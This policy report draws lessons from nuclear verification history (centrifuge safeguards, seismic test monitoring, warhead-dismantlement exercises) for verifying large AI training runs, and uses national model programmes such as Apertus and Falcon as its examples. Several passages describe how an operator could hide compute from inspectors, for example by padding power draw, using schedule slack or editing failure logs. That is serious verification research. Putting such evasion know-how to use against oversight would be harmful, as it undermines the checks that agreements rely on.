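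In November 1980, six technology holders, meaning states that were building or operating centrifuges, began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on how to safeguard centrifuge enrichment plants. They were the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Menzel (1984), who had led the American delegation, reported in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years they chose an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access.

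Under this approach, inspectors may enter the cascade hall only a few times a year, without the operator knowing when they will come. Four to twelve visits were usual at a plant with a capacity of up to a million units a year, and the operator had to let the inspectors in within two hours of their request. Two hours is long enough for staff to cover a sensitive component, but probably too short to undo a large change to the pipework.

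If n visits come at random times, the chance that at least one falls during a forbidden production campaign of d days is about

1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ

With twelve visits a year, inspectors have a 64% chance of arriving during a 30-day campaign, but only a 12% chance if it lasts four days. Boyer and colleagues similarly concluded that unannounced visits could catch such production only if the operator needed 20 to 30 days to make enough for a bomb, which is likely only in small plants. The compromise therefore suited the plants of the early 1980s better than the larger ones that followed. Inspectors later began to wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium, which can remain after a campaign ends.

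Britain and the United States also promised to accept this approach at their own centrifuge plants, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states with nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Without that promise, the other four would have had to show inspectors more than their competitors did.

### What the technology holders contributed

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, April 1981) illustrates what engineers who knew enrichment plants could add. It considers how inspectors might work in a centrifuge plant that the United States was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. Gordon, Stewart and their colleagues came from three national laboratories and Union Carbide, a contractor that ran enrichment facilities for the government.

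They began with the steps a cheat would have to take, such as bringing in extra uranium, altering the cascades, drawing off the product or storing the waste. For each step, they asked whether an inspector in the hall could detect it. They then combined possible instruments, places to use them and ways to operate them into 290 options, discarded all but 84 as impractical, and eventually proposed ten strategies for closer study.

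Knowledge of the building mattered at every stage. The machines stood so close together that the only open floor was a central aisle. Enriched uranium left the cascades at the ends of the building and depleted uranium left near the aisle, which affected where a detector would be useful. The team found that radiation detectors could reveal highly enriched uranium, but only direct observation of the equipment could confirm that the plant matched its declared design.

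Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the hall. Plant staff could carry a sealed detector between the machines while the inspector waited outside, but the inspector would need proof of the detector's location at each moment. The team thought this was the most technically difficult option and possibly impractical. Staff could also install and service fixed monitors that inspectors checked remotely, but nobody had any experience with this arrangement. Designers of AI verification face much the same choice in deciding whether a data centre's own technicians may install the monitoring devices.

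A small group of Union Carbide employees made many of these judgements, some on very limited experimental evidence. The laboratories' scientists knew a lot about radiation detectors, but they could have learned that without running a centrifuge plant. Knowledge of the building and the pipes was hard to find elsewhere. The United States cancelled the Portsmouth plant in 1985, so the team never saw its ideas tested there at full scale.

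### How their interests delayed and narrowed the result

The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco and wanted to negotiate as a bloc. Walker found that they spent much of the project's first year trying to reconcile their positions, and that some of these efforts failed. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch government would make its own agreement with the inspectorate about the Almelo plant, against their wishes.

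Walker accepts that the partnership slowed an arrangement for Almelo. But he argues that shared ownership helps prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the combination of shared ownership and the limited access the partners finally accepted was worth more than a separate Dutch deal. The argument is reasonable, although Khan had obtained the designs through this same partnership.

Boyer and colleagues explain that the final approach addressed the production of highly enriched uranium and the theft of declared uranium, but not undeclared feed. An operator could bring in uranium that the inspectors didn't know about, enrich it to the plant's normal level, and send it to a secret plant for further enrichment. A visitor might see nothing unusual, because the cascades would be operating as designed.

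The technology holders knew about this problem. Gordon and colleagues had listed undeclared production of low-enriched uranium among the things inspectors should rule out, though they considered highly enriched uranium more important. The six states may not have gone further because of the dispute over whether to look for undeclared activities, or because of the burden of extra inspections on their companies. In either case, better engineers would not have solved the problem.

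The IAEA later closed this gap with random inspections and a system called the mailbox. The operator regularly enters data about its uranium cylinders into a secure electronic box and cannot change an entry afterwards. Inspectors then arrive without warning and compare the entries with the cylinders. Checkpoint fingerprints would serve the same purpose in an AI training run.

Measuring uranium as it enters and leaves does not fully replace access to the hall. In the largest plant that Boyer and colleagues modelled, about 118 tonnes of uranium-235 pass through each year. A measurement error of 0.2% would be 236 kilograms, about three times the amount the IAEA treats as significant in low-enriched uranium, so an operator could hide a diversion within normal accounting errors.

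The technology holders have continued to help inspectors since the negotiations ended. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* describes a programme that has given the IAEA expert advice since 1981, as well as access to facilities where inspectors can train. In August 2024 Urenco (2024) announced a centre at its British site for testing verification equipment and training people to use it. An inspector from a country without a centrifuge plant can therefore learn what one looks like, if a plant's owner grants access.

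### Detecting explosions from a distance

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Governments could not yet agree on a reliable way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Both send waves through the earth, which seismologists record with instruments called seismometers.

Experts from eight countries had discussed the problem in Geneva in 1958. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the British delegation proposed about 170 land stations, each with around ten seismometers. The network would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100.

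Weapons builders did not always give reliable accounts of what seismologists could detect. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed America's nuclear weapons, set off its first contained underground explosion in 1957. It announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected the explosion. After other scientists protested, the figure rose to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. That figure was not very reliable either, because the recording contained many other signals of about the same size that day.

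An array of seismometers can detect much weaker signals than a single seismometer. Its computer shifts the recordings in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up in all of them, then adds them together. The wave grows with every recording added, while the background vibrations partly cancel out. In the ideal case, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √N with N seismometers, or about 11.5 with 132.

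Seismologists also need to decide what caused the signal. When an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the explosion tends to produce weaker waves along the surface, so comparing the two kinds of wave is a useful test. A source many kilometres underground is almost certainly an earthquake, because nobody can drill deep enough to put a bomb there. Neither test requires knowing how to design a bomb.

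### Sweden, Norway and the Group of Scientific Experts

In 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left another expert meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would not produce a monitoring system. Console credits them with the idea of a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. In March 1976 Sweden submitted two working papers on a test ban to the disarmament conference, one of which dealt with international monitoring and gave an example of a possible network. In July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

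Sixteen states attended its first session that August. Among them, only the United States had a nuclear arsenal, though India had exploded a device in 1974. The Soviet Union and Britain joined within a year. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Frode Ringdal of Norway was the group's scientific secretary for twenty years.

Ringdal worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that developed around an unusually large seismic array. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna wrote the institute's history as insiders in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The United States proposed the array in 1967 because the geology of south-eastern Norway was good for recording Soviet tests. The array originally had 132 short-period seismometers in 22 groups, spread over an area 110 kilometres across. American defence agencies paid Norway's defence research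 establishment 41 million kroner to build it, about 400 million in today's money, and supplied much of the equipment separately. About 100 IBM employees in Washington wrote the software.

Norway had never tried to build a nuclear bomb, but within a few years its scientists were running one of the world's best seismic stations, NORSAR. It started with a scientific staff of four and invited researchers from the United States, the Soviet Union and elsewhere for long working stays. By 1984 it had recorded about 70,000 earthquakes and more than 500 presumed nuclear explosions, according to Norway's *Seismic Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1984).

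Sverre Lodgaard, a Norwegian arms control specialist, writes that when experts checked the array's recordings against American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, NORSAR "had them all". That would be remarkable, since both countries carried out some very small tests. A station can also record an explosion without its staff recognising it at the time.

The array depended on American money, and in 1976 the US agency that financed it changed its priorities and reduced the array's size. NORSAR's staff responded by working with American scientists to design a much smaller array for detecting weak signals from within 3,000 kilometres. This array, called NORESS, opened in 1985 and became a model for stations in other countries. The United States also did much to advance the wider science, spending about $450 million on seismic research for test monitoring by 1970. Norway and Sweden could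 take part without nuclear weapons, but they benefited from research that a nuclear power had paid for.

The Group of Scientific Experts developed its system through repeated trials. Stations first exchanged short summaries of each signal, including its arrival time and strength, over the telex network that weather services used. The group held trials in 1980 and 1981 and a first global test in 1984. In the second global test, in 1991, stations also sent full recordings to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A third test, from 1995 to 2000, included a prototype of the permanent data centre. The signals came mostly from ordinary earthquakes, so the scientists could test almost the whole system without a nuclear explosion.

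Politics slowed this group too. Norwegian scientists demonstrated a cheap device for sending full recordings in 1982 and exchanged data with several foreign observatories. But the Soviet Union did not propose an international exchange of such recordings until August 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

The experts had a tested design ready when negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring facilities, which also detect sound waves and collect radioactive particles. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network has detected all six North Korean tests. Ringdal and colleagues point out that the treaty leaves member states to judge whether a suspicious event was a violation. Norway therefore needs NORSAR's experts to interpret the data even though an international centre collects it.

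### How much Sweden owed to its own weapons research

Sweden would be a poor example of a verifier without the technology if its seismologists had gained their expertise by trying to build a bomb. Sweden began a well-funded nuclear weapons research programme in 1946. According to Johan Bergenäs's history of Swedish nuclear policy, the work included plutonium production, delivery systems, and the testing and assembly of weapons. The National Defence Research Institute (FOA) took responsibility for the programme. According to Jonter and Rosengren's *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (2012), FOA had concluded by 1955 that Sweden could produce nuclear weapons if it had the plutonium. The cabinet held its first meeting on the subject that November, according to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* in Physics Today.

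Sweden argued for disarmament abroad while keeping its own nuclear option open. It gave up that option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968.

The same institute, FOA, employed the seismologists Ericsson, Dahlman and Israelsson. Ericsson and Dahlman were members of a Nordic committee on detecting nuclear tests in 1966, two years before Sweden formally renounced the bomb. Sweden's seismic observatory at Hagfors began work in 1969. Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons found its early paper records in the storage of FOA's successor, as they report in *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms*.

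It is less clear that the seismologists learned from the bomb programme. Ringdal and colleagues describe detection seismology in the Nordic countries as "a young science" in 1967, when the committee reported. By then, Sweden had been studying nuclear weapons for two decades. But it never tested one, so its seismologists had to learn from recordings of earthquakes and other countries' tests, as the Norwegians did.

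Sweden's weapons programme probably contributed a laboratory, a supply of physicists and a government used to asking them for advice. It also created a political motive for disarmament work. *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as "an exit" from the weapons plans, because it gave both sides of the domestic debate something to support. Sweden's experience therefore only weakly supports the view that states must build a technology before they can verify it. Norway is a clearer counterexample, although it had a rich ally to pay for its equipment.

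FOA's history suggests that if a national AI programme fails to produce competitive models, the government could stop training them but keep the institute and have its engineers work on verification. It would have to do so soon, before their knowledge of chips and training methods went out of date.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Measuring the size of an explosion proved harder than detecting it. A US-Soviet treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the other's yields from the strength of the seismic waves. Seismologists commonly use these formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites:

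Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The formulas differ because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves. A permitted Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would put it at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. For years, American officials corrected too little for this difference, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

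American experts had more experience of nuclear explosions than almost anyone, but much of it came from Nevada, and this biased their estimates of explosions elsewhere. An engineer who judges a foreign training run by the utilisation of a cluster at home could make the same kind of mistake.

In 1988 the two governments tried a direct comparison, the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could compare this figure with the signals that reached distant stations. Ringdal and colleagues credit NORSAR with helping to resolve a disagreement connected with the experiment.

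Only a state with nuclear weapons and a test site could host this comparison, and the visiting teams had to work within metres of the host's secrets. The comparison helped the two governments agree on new verification rules in 1990, after which the 1974 treaty entered into force. Seismologists from countries without nuclear weapons could improve their estimates, but they had to wait for the nuclear powers to provide explosions of known size.

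### Norwegian inspectors and British warheads

A more direct test of a verifier without nuclear weapons began in 2007, when Britain and Norway started to study how a state could prove it had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway make nuclear weapons, so the British could not let Norwegian inspectors learn how a warhead works. The inspectors still had to satisfy themselves that the object was a warhead and that nobody swapped it for something else as it moved through the building.

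In the first large exercise, held in Norway in 2009, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a mock weapon, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of the nuclear material. British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, so they experienced an inspection from the side that normally knows less. In a second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, Norwegians played inspectors under managed access.

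The two countries also built an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host needs to know that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector needs to know that the host has not rigged the light to turn green. British and Norwegian engineers designed it together so that each side could examine every part. Norway knew enough about radiation detectors and electronics to work as an equal partner.

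Norwegian specialists could check the seals on the container, follow the container through the building and examine the detector. They could not independently determine what radiation a real British warhead should give off, so a host might choose a test that a fake would pass. A joint project can reduce this problem, but inspectors still depend on the owner for some information. The exercises involved two allies and no real warhead, so they are better evidence about equipment and procedures than about how well Norwegians could inspect a hostile host.

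Norway has since tried to give more countries this kind of practice. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) reports a consultation on a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a new expert group within the United Nations. Specialists from states with and without nuclear weapons would develop technical tools together, and the group would train people from countries with little experience. The Group of Scientific Experts inspired the proposal, but the new group would study problems that might come up in future agreements rather than design a system for one treaty.

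Unlike Norway, Brazil enriches uranium in its own centrifuges, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over panels that hid the machines from inspectors. A group that includes states that have the technology can hear their objections early, though those states may also try to limit what the group proposes. Diplomats at the consultation asked who would belong to the group and who would pay for it. NORSAR's American funding suggests that the question of payment is important.

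### Measuring from outside and working inside

Seismologists could work without access to the test sites partly because a country testing a bomb cannot stop the shock wave from crossing its borders. Their science was also already established and studied the same waves for other reasons, and earthquakes gave them constant practice. Centrifuge inspectors had none of these advantages. A plant making reactor fuel and one making weapons material can look alike from outside, and no civilian profession studied secret centrifuge halls from a distance.

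Large AI data centres have some features that would be hard to hide, such as power lines, cooling equipment and buildings that satellites can photograph. Specialists in electricity grids or satellite images could therefore help find undeclared sites without having trained a model. A government with no national model programme could build this skill, as Norway did with seismology, especially if an ally shared its satellite data.

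It is much harder to tell from outside what a known cluster is computing. An operator can keep the power draw steady with useless calculations, whereas no country can choose to make a large underground explosion produce the waves of an ordinary earthquake. Inspectors would have to look at records, network connections or the chips. As with centrifuges, people who have run such a site would be best at listing the ways to misuse it, so those designing the rules would want them involved from the start. The designers would also want someone with no stake in the site to check which of those ways the final rules don't cover.

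Most states with national model programmes fall between Norway and the six centrifuge owners. They know how training works, but few operate clusters as large as those an agreement would cover. They could still practise on harmless events, as seismologists do. Two or three national programmes could exchange logs and checkpoints from ordinary training runs, try to reproduce short stretches of each other's work, and record every discrepancy that has an innocent cause. The governments could start this without a treaty, and it would give future inspectors examples of normal faults and restarts from different chips and teams.

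## What national model programmes teach the states that run them

Switzerland has already published much of what such an exchange of logs and checkpoints would need. In September 2025 the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, two language models they had trained from scratch on the public supercomputer Alps. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models and their training, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of training them on that machine. Both papers are insiders' accounts. Employees of the suppliers Nvidia and HPE helped write the second, though it lists faults in their products in some detail.

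### The Apertus run

The larger model has 70 billion parameters and the smaller one 8 billion. The team trained each on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. For the larger model, they used between 2,048 and 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips and estimated the compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. The team's figure is higher because it also includes the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones.

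At full size, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so it performed about

723 × (6.74 × 10²⁴) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

The chip's maximum is roughly 10¹⁵, so utilisation was about 33%, or 30% by the simpler rule. An inspector comparing two developers' utilisation would have to ask how each one calculated it. Utilisation also depends on cluster size. When the team tested the same job on different numbers of chips, each chip in a group of 4,096 did only about 80% as much work as each chip in a group of 32, mostly because of the time the chips spent communicating.

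At 723 tokens a second each, 4,096 chips would finish the training in 59 days. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic, even for a team that has its software ready, because of restarts and other overheads. In the extra month, a cluster at full speed could perform another 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half as many as in the declared run. Even an honestly declared schedule therefore leaves a lot of room for hidden work, and an inspector would need detailed logs to check how the chips were used during that month.

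The mathematics of the run went smoothly, with no large jumps in error that the team couldn't explain, but the machines caused much more trouble. Training speed varied widely early in the run, partly because other scientists' jobs were slowing the shared storage and partly because of a faulty feature in Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the chips. Computers kept crashing because of a bug in the Linux operating system that had been fixed in 2022, but the newest version approved for Alps did not include the fix. Another bug, in Nvidia's software for preparing code, rarely appeared in small tests but stopped almost every large job from starting. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water.

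The engineers expected a failure every few hours, so they saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full size. They also kept spare computers ready to replace broken ones.

### What an honest run looks like

The early part of the Apertus training run was so slow that a verifier might have suspected the cluster of being used for hidden work. A verifier who studied the run's speed records would learn how slowly a cluster doing only its declared work can run before engineers find the cause, and how suddenly it speeds up when they do.

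The rest of the record contains other things that might look suspicious:

- The team originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and extended the run to 15 trillion while it was under way.
- After 4.4 trillion tokens, it doubled both the number of chips and the amount of data in each step.
- Changes in the mixture of training data made the error jump abruptly, much as it might where a cheat had joined two runs together.
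- The error calculation once failed completely, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the work.

The team also tried training the smaller model with 8-bit numbers. This was 26% faster, but the error rose after about 300 billion tokens and the team discarded the work. By the usual rule, the experiment took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the smaller model's total. None of that work went into the released model, so an auditor who compared chip-hours with finished models would have found a small gap with an innocent cause.

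The engineers switched on an Nvidia feature that shifts power from a chip's memory to its processor, so training ran faster within the same power limit. An inspector who estimated operations from power use alone would have missed the speedup.

Failures are also useful evidence. The openly released model BLOOM had one or two chip failures a week on 384 chips, or roughly one per 43,000 chip-hours, according to its builders' report (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once per 51,000 chip-hours. The two teams used different chips and counted slightly different things, so the similarity may be partly luck. But at a similar rate, a run on 4,096 chips should stop more than 100 times in 59 days. An experienced inspector would suspect that a developer's log showing only three stops had been edited.

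The Swiss team behind Apertus published its training code, intermediate checkpoints, error curves from training and scripts for recreating the data. Outsiders can study the curves to learn what the record of a genuine training run looks like. Practising recomputation is more demanding. At the team's speeds, repeating the 250 steps between two late checkpoints would take 128 chips about 13 hours, which a university could afford. But the verifier would need the training data in exactly the same order, and checkpoints that include the running averages the training method uses to adjust the parameters. The parameters alone would not be enough, because Apertus used an unusual method with an especially long memory of past adjustments.

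Hernández-Cano and colleagues did something similar with another team's work. To compare their design with OLMo 2, an open American model, they ran that project's data software, saved the exact tokens it produced and trained their own model on them for 20,000 steps. This required them to make someone else's system produce the right data, which is a large part of recomputation, although they were not checking whether the American team had told the truth.

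### Rented chips and borrowed models

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, more than Apertus, but training it took only about 3.9 × 10²³ operations because it was trained on far less text. The company Hugging Face coordinated hundreds of researchers from many countries, who built the model on a French public supercomputer. France supplied the machine and its operators, but people who had never worked for the French state held much of the knowledge about the model.

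The United Arab Emirates rented the computers for its national model from Amazon. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei et al., 2023) reports that the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's data centres. By the usual rule, this took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half as many as Apertus. Amazon maintained the machines, but the connections between them were slower than on a purpose-built AI cluster, so the team wrote its own software to cope. Its engineers would therefore know something useful about one verification problem, which is how slow a network has to be to prevent large-scale training.

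Greece's public Institute for Language and Speech Processing made the Greek model Meltemi by further training a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on 40 billion tokens. That required about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, one four-thousandth as many as the Apertus run. Singapore's SEA-LION programme has adapted several foreign models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the programme chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what data went into it and how the Swiss trained it.

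A team that fine-tunes an open model gets practice with data and tests, and can also read how the model's builders dealt with crashes. But reading that a driver fault slowed the training is different from spending a week working out whether the fault lies in the driver, the network or the team's own code. Inspectors will have to work out such explanations themselves, because nobody will have written them down in advance.

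### How far national runs are from the frontier

The gap in operations is smaller than one might expect. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than 15 times the Apertus figure. In July 2026 the Swiss released Apertus 1.5, which continues the training of the first version. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens. That brings its total to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's rules and Anthropic's proposal, so Swiss engineers have never carried out a run that such rules would cover.

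The gap in computing equipment is much larger. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a group of mid-sized democracies would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips over four years, with 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, to match one major American company. Leicht warns that these numbers could be off by a lot. Alps has 10,752 GH200s, which are an older generation, and the Apertus run used at most 4,096 of them. A leading company needs far more chips because, besides the final training run, it uses them for thousands of experiments, for the AI agents that write its code, and for reinforcement learning.

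Cost projections show a similar gap but deserve some suspicion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion. It extended past growth rates from 2025 estimates and repeated its data source's warning that this method is unreliable. The training-run figure may also be too high, since outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

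Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version's capabilities were about two years behind those of the best American models when it came out. It was particularly weak at programming, mathematics and reasoning. The model lagged partly because its training data excluded material from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. But a difference of less than fifteenfold in operations probably doesn't explain the rest of the lag. Much of it must come from methods that the leading companies keep secret and that a national programme therefore cannot teach its engineers.

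Reinforcement learning shows how quickly experience runs out. Coles and colleagues found that the available software, which has to run inference and training at the same time, had seen little use on large machines. One fault occurred when two programs on the same computer happened to choose the same network port. The chance of this was about 0.6% on one computer, but on 256 computers the chance of at least one collision was

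1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

which is close to the 78% that the team reported. A team with eight such computers would see the fault in about one start in twenty and might never track it down. The Swiss did track it down, but their reinforcement learning jobs ran for only 18 to 24 hours at a time. Engineers at a leading company have probably met a whole range of faults that appear only in longer runs on more chips.

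Some lessons should still apply at a larger scale. Storage and networks will still cause slowdowns that look like bad programming, plans will change halfway through, and chips will break. Coles and colleagues concluded that stability depended more on how the drivers, memory, network and storage interacted than on the model's design. An inspector who has learned this will ask to see the storage logs as well as the training code.

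Numbers carry over less well. The Swiss figure of 33% utilisation, for example, is specific to one chip, an unusual network and 16-bit arithmetic. An engineer from Apertus would be well suited to inspecting a cluster of 5,000 chips and could probably lead the questioning at a much larger one. The engineer should still be accompanied by someone who has recently tuned that type of system.

### Where the engineers go

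The two universities and CSCS, rather than a ministry, trained Apertus. All 17 members of the core team belonged to the universities, while 15 of the 16 people credited with work on the infrastructure came from CSCS. The people who know how to train the model and the people who know how to run the supercomputer therefore work at different institutions, and a Swiss government that wanted inspectors would have to borrow staff from both.

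University teams change quickly. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the new version, credits at least seven of the original core team. But only two of the seven people it lists under pretraining, the main stage of training on text, had worked on pretraining for the first version. Another member of the original pretraining group had moved to the work on images and sound. This turnover gives more people experience of a large training run, and more should get it because the team plans regular updates over the coming years (CSCS, 2026). But a government that needs an inspector in 2030 cannot assume that the people who fixed the crashes of 2025 will still be at the university.

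CSCS is more likely to retain what it learned, because its engineers run the machine for many kinds of science and will still have jobs when a particular model is finished. Coles and colleagues report that the project strengthened the centre's expertise, and the centre has begun to turn some of that expertise into tools. One of them, the saturation scorer, combines many hardware measurements into a simple estimate of how close a chip is to its limit. CSCS designed it for scientists who want to speed up their programs. An inspector could use something similar to judge whether a declared utilisation is believable, although code padded with unnecessary work could raise the score.

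CSCS engineers found a way around the Linux bug and rewrote one part of the model's code to run about 20% faster, but they needed help from their suppliers, Nvidia and HPE, to trace a fault in the network software. The suppliers know more about such software than any of their customers. A state that asked them to explain an odd reading at a foreign site would be relying on companies that also sell to the site's owner.

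When a state builds a model with a contractor, some of the expertise it pays for can end up elsewhere, as happened with Falcon in the Emirates. Several of Falcon's engineers came from LightOn, a French company. Three of them, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded their own company, Adaptive ML, in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, who led the work on Falcon's web data, went to Hugging Face and later led the creation of FineWeb-2, the collection from which the Swiss model Apertus took its multilingual text. The institute in Abu Dhabi has released more Falcon models since then, so it evidently kept or replaced enough people to continue.

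People left BLOOM for industry too. Teven Le Scao and Lucile Saulnier, who co-authored BLOOM, also co-authored Mistral's first model in 2023. For the French government, this is better than losing them abroad, since it could try to recruit them later. But a French inspectorate might have to examine Mistral, and Mistral can pay more than a ministry. A government that pays companies to build its national models, as South Korea does, faces this difficulty from the start.

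A government could write its contract so that it learns more from the training run. It could require that a few of its own engineers work on the run from beginning to end, and that the contractor hand over complete logs, including those of failed experiments. It could also pay some of the people who built the model to remain available for inspections or exercises. These terms would cost little compared with the chips, but officials who judge a programme by the quality of its chatbot have little reason to think of them.

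### Whether the knowledge is worth the cost

Abecassis and colleagues make the most ambitious case for building models, proposing that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data to train models at or near the frontier. They expect this to protect the members' sovereignty, economies and security, and give them more influence over global rules. They are much less enthusiastic about separate national efforts, which they consider expensive, repetitive and likely to stay behind.

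The blueprint mentions verification only in a footnote, which says that better verification technology might one day make it safer to rent computing power abroad. This is a little surprising, because one of the authors, Ben Harack, also led the University of Oxford's report on verifying AI agreements. Some of the blueprint's arguments still apply to verification. The authors say that even a project that failed to reach the frontier would strengthen the government and leave behind people able to engage deeply with frontier technology. They also want members to own most of their computing equipment, which would produce more of the cluster operators that inspectorates need.

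Joint development would not spread this knowledge evenly. The proposal is for a few central facilities, fewer than there are member states, so that talented people can work together. A country that contributed money but hosted no facility might get access to the model but gain very few experienced engineers, unless it sent its own staff to work there and brought them back.

Leicht goes further, arguing that a country that really needs its own frontier AI has to compete at full scale, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years, and that anything smaller is "sovereignty theatre". But Leicht thinks mid-sized countries would do better to use AI well, build bargaining power and negotiate secure access to American models. On this view, Apertus is irrelevant. Its leaders might partly agree, since Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich told CSCS that the project is "not about competing with frontier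 models".

Leicht's standard makes sense for economic and military power, but smaller runs may still be useful for verification. An inspector needs to recognise a false record, and the Swiss engineers who documented the crashes and slowdowns in training Apertus would be better at that than most civil servants, however poorly the model does in mathematics. Inspectors from the largest projects could hardly claim to be neutral, because a coalition with 3 million chips would be one of the parties that an agreement had to restrain.

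The better objection to building models for the sake of verification is that the money could achieve more elsewhere. The main Apertus run used around 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost $12 million. That is not far below £15 million, which Tom Milton of Amodo gave as the upper limit of total spending on technical research for international AI agreements. A state could instead fund such research, as Milton urges Britain to do, or specialise, as Finland did in chemical analysis.

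A state could also buy training experience in smaller quantities. Using 4,096 chips for a week would cost about $1.4 million at the same price. A team could spend that week starting a large run, breaking it in various ways and asking colleagues to work out from the logs what had happened. The team would learn a lot about faults without finishing a model.

But it would miss some of them. Coles and colleagues say months of continuous work revealed weaknesses that artificial tests rarely uncover, and that long runs made rare failures common enough to matter. A real deadline probably helped too, because engineers on an exercise they could abandon might not have kept at it for eight months or traced a crash all the way down to the operating system.

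Training a large model just to produce inspectors looks like poor value, especially on rented chips. But a country that already wants a model in its own languages can gain the knowledge at almost no extra cost if it saves the logs and keeps a few of the engineers. Switzerland has saved its logs better than most. It could keep engineers by creating a handful of permanent posts at CSCS for people who would spend part of each year reconstructing other teams' training runs.

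## How South Korea checked whether its national models were trained from scratch

South Korea's government already has to judge other people's training runs. It pays several companies to build national models and requires them to train from scratch, so it needs to know whether they did. In January 2026 the head of another AI firm accused one of these companies of adapting a Chinese model, but the accusation collapsed within three days. Later that month the government removed a different company from the program for using parts of a Chinese model, though the company had disclosed doing so.

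### The programme and its rule

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to judge their models about every six months and eliminate one team each time until two were left. The teams were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

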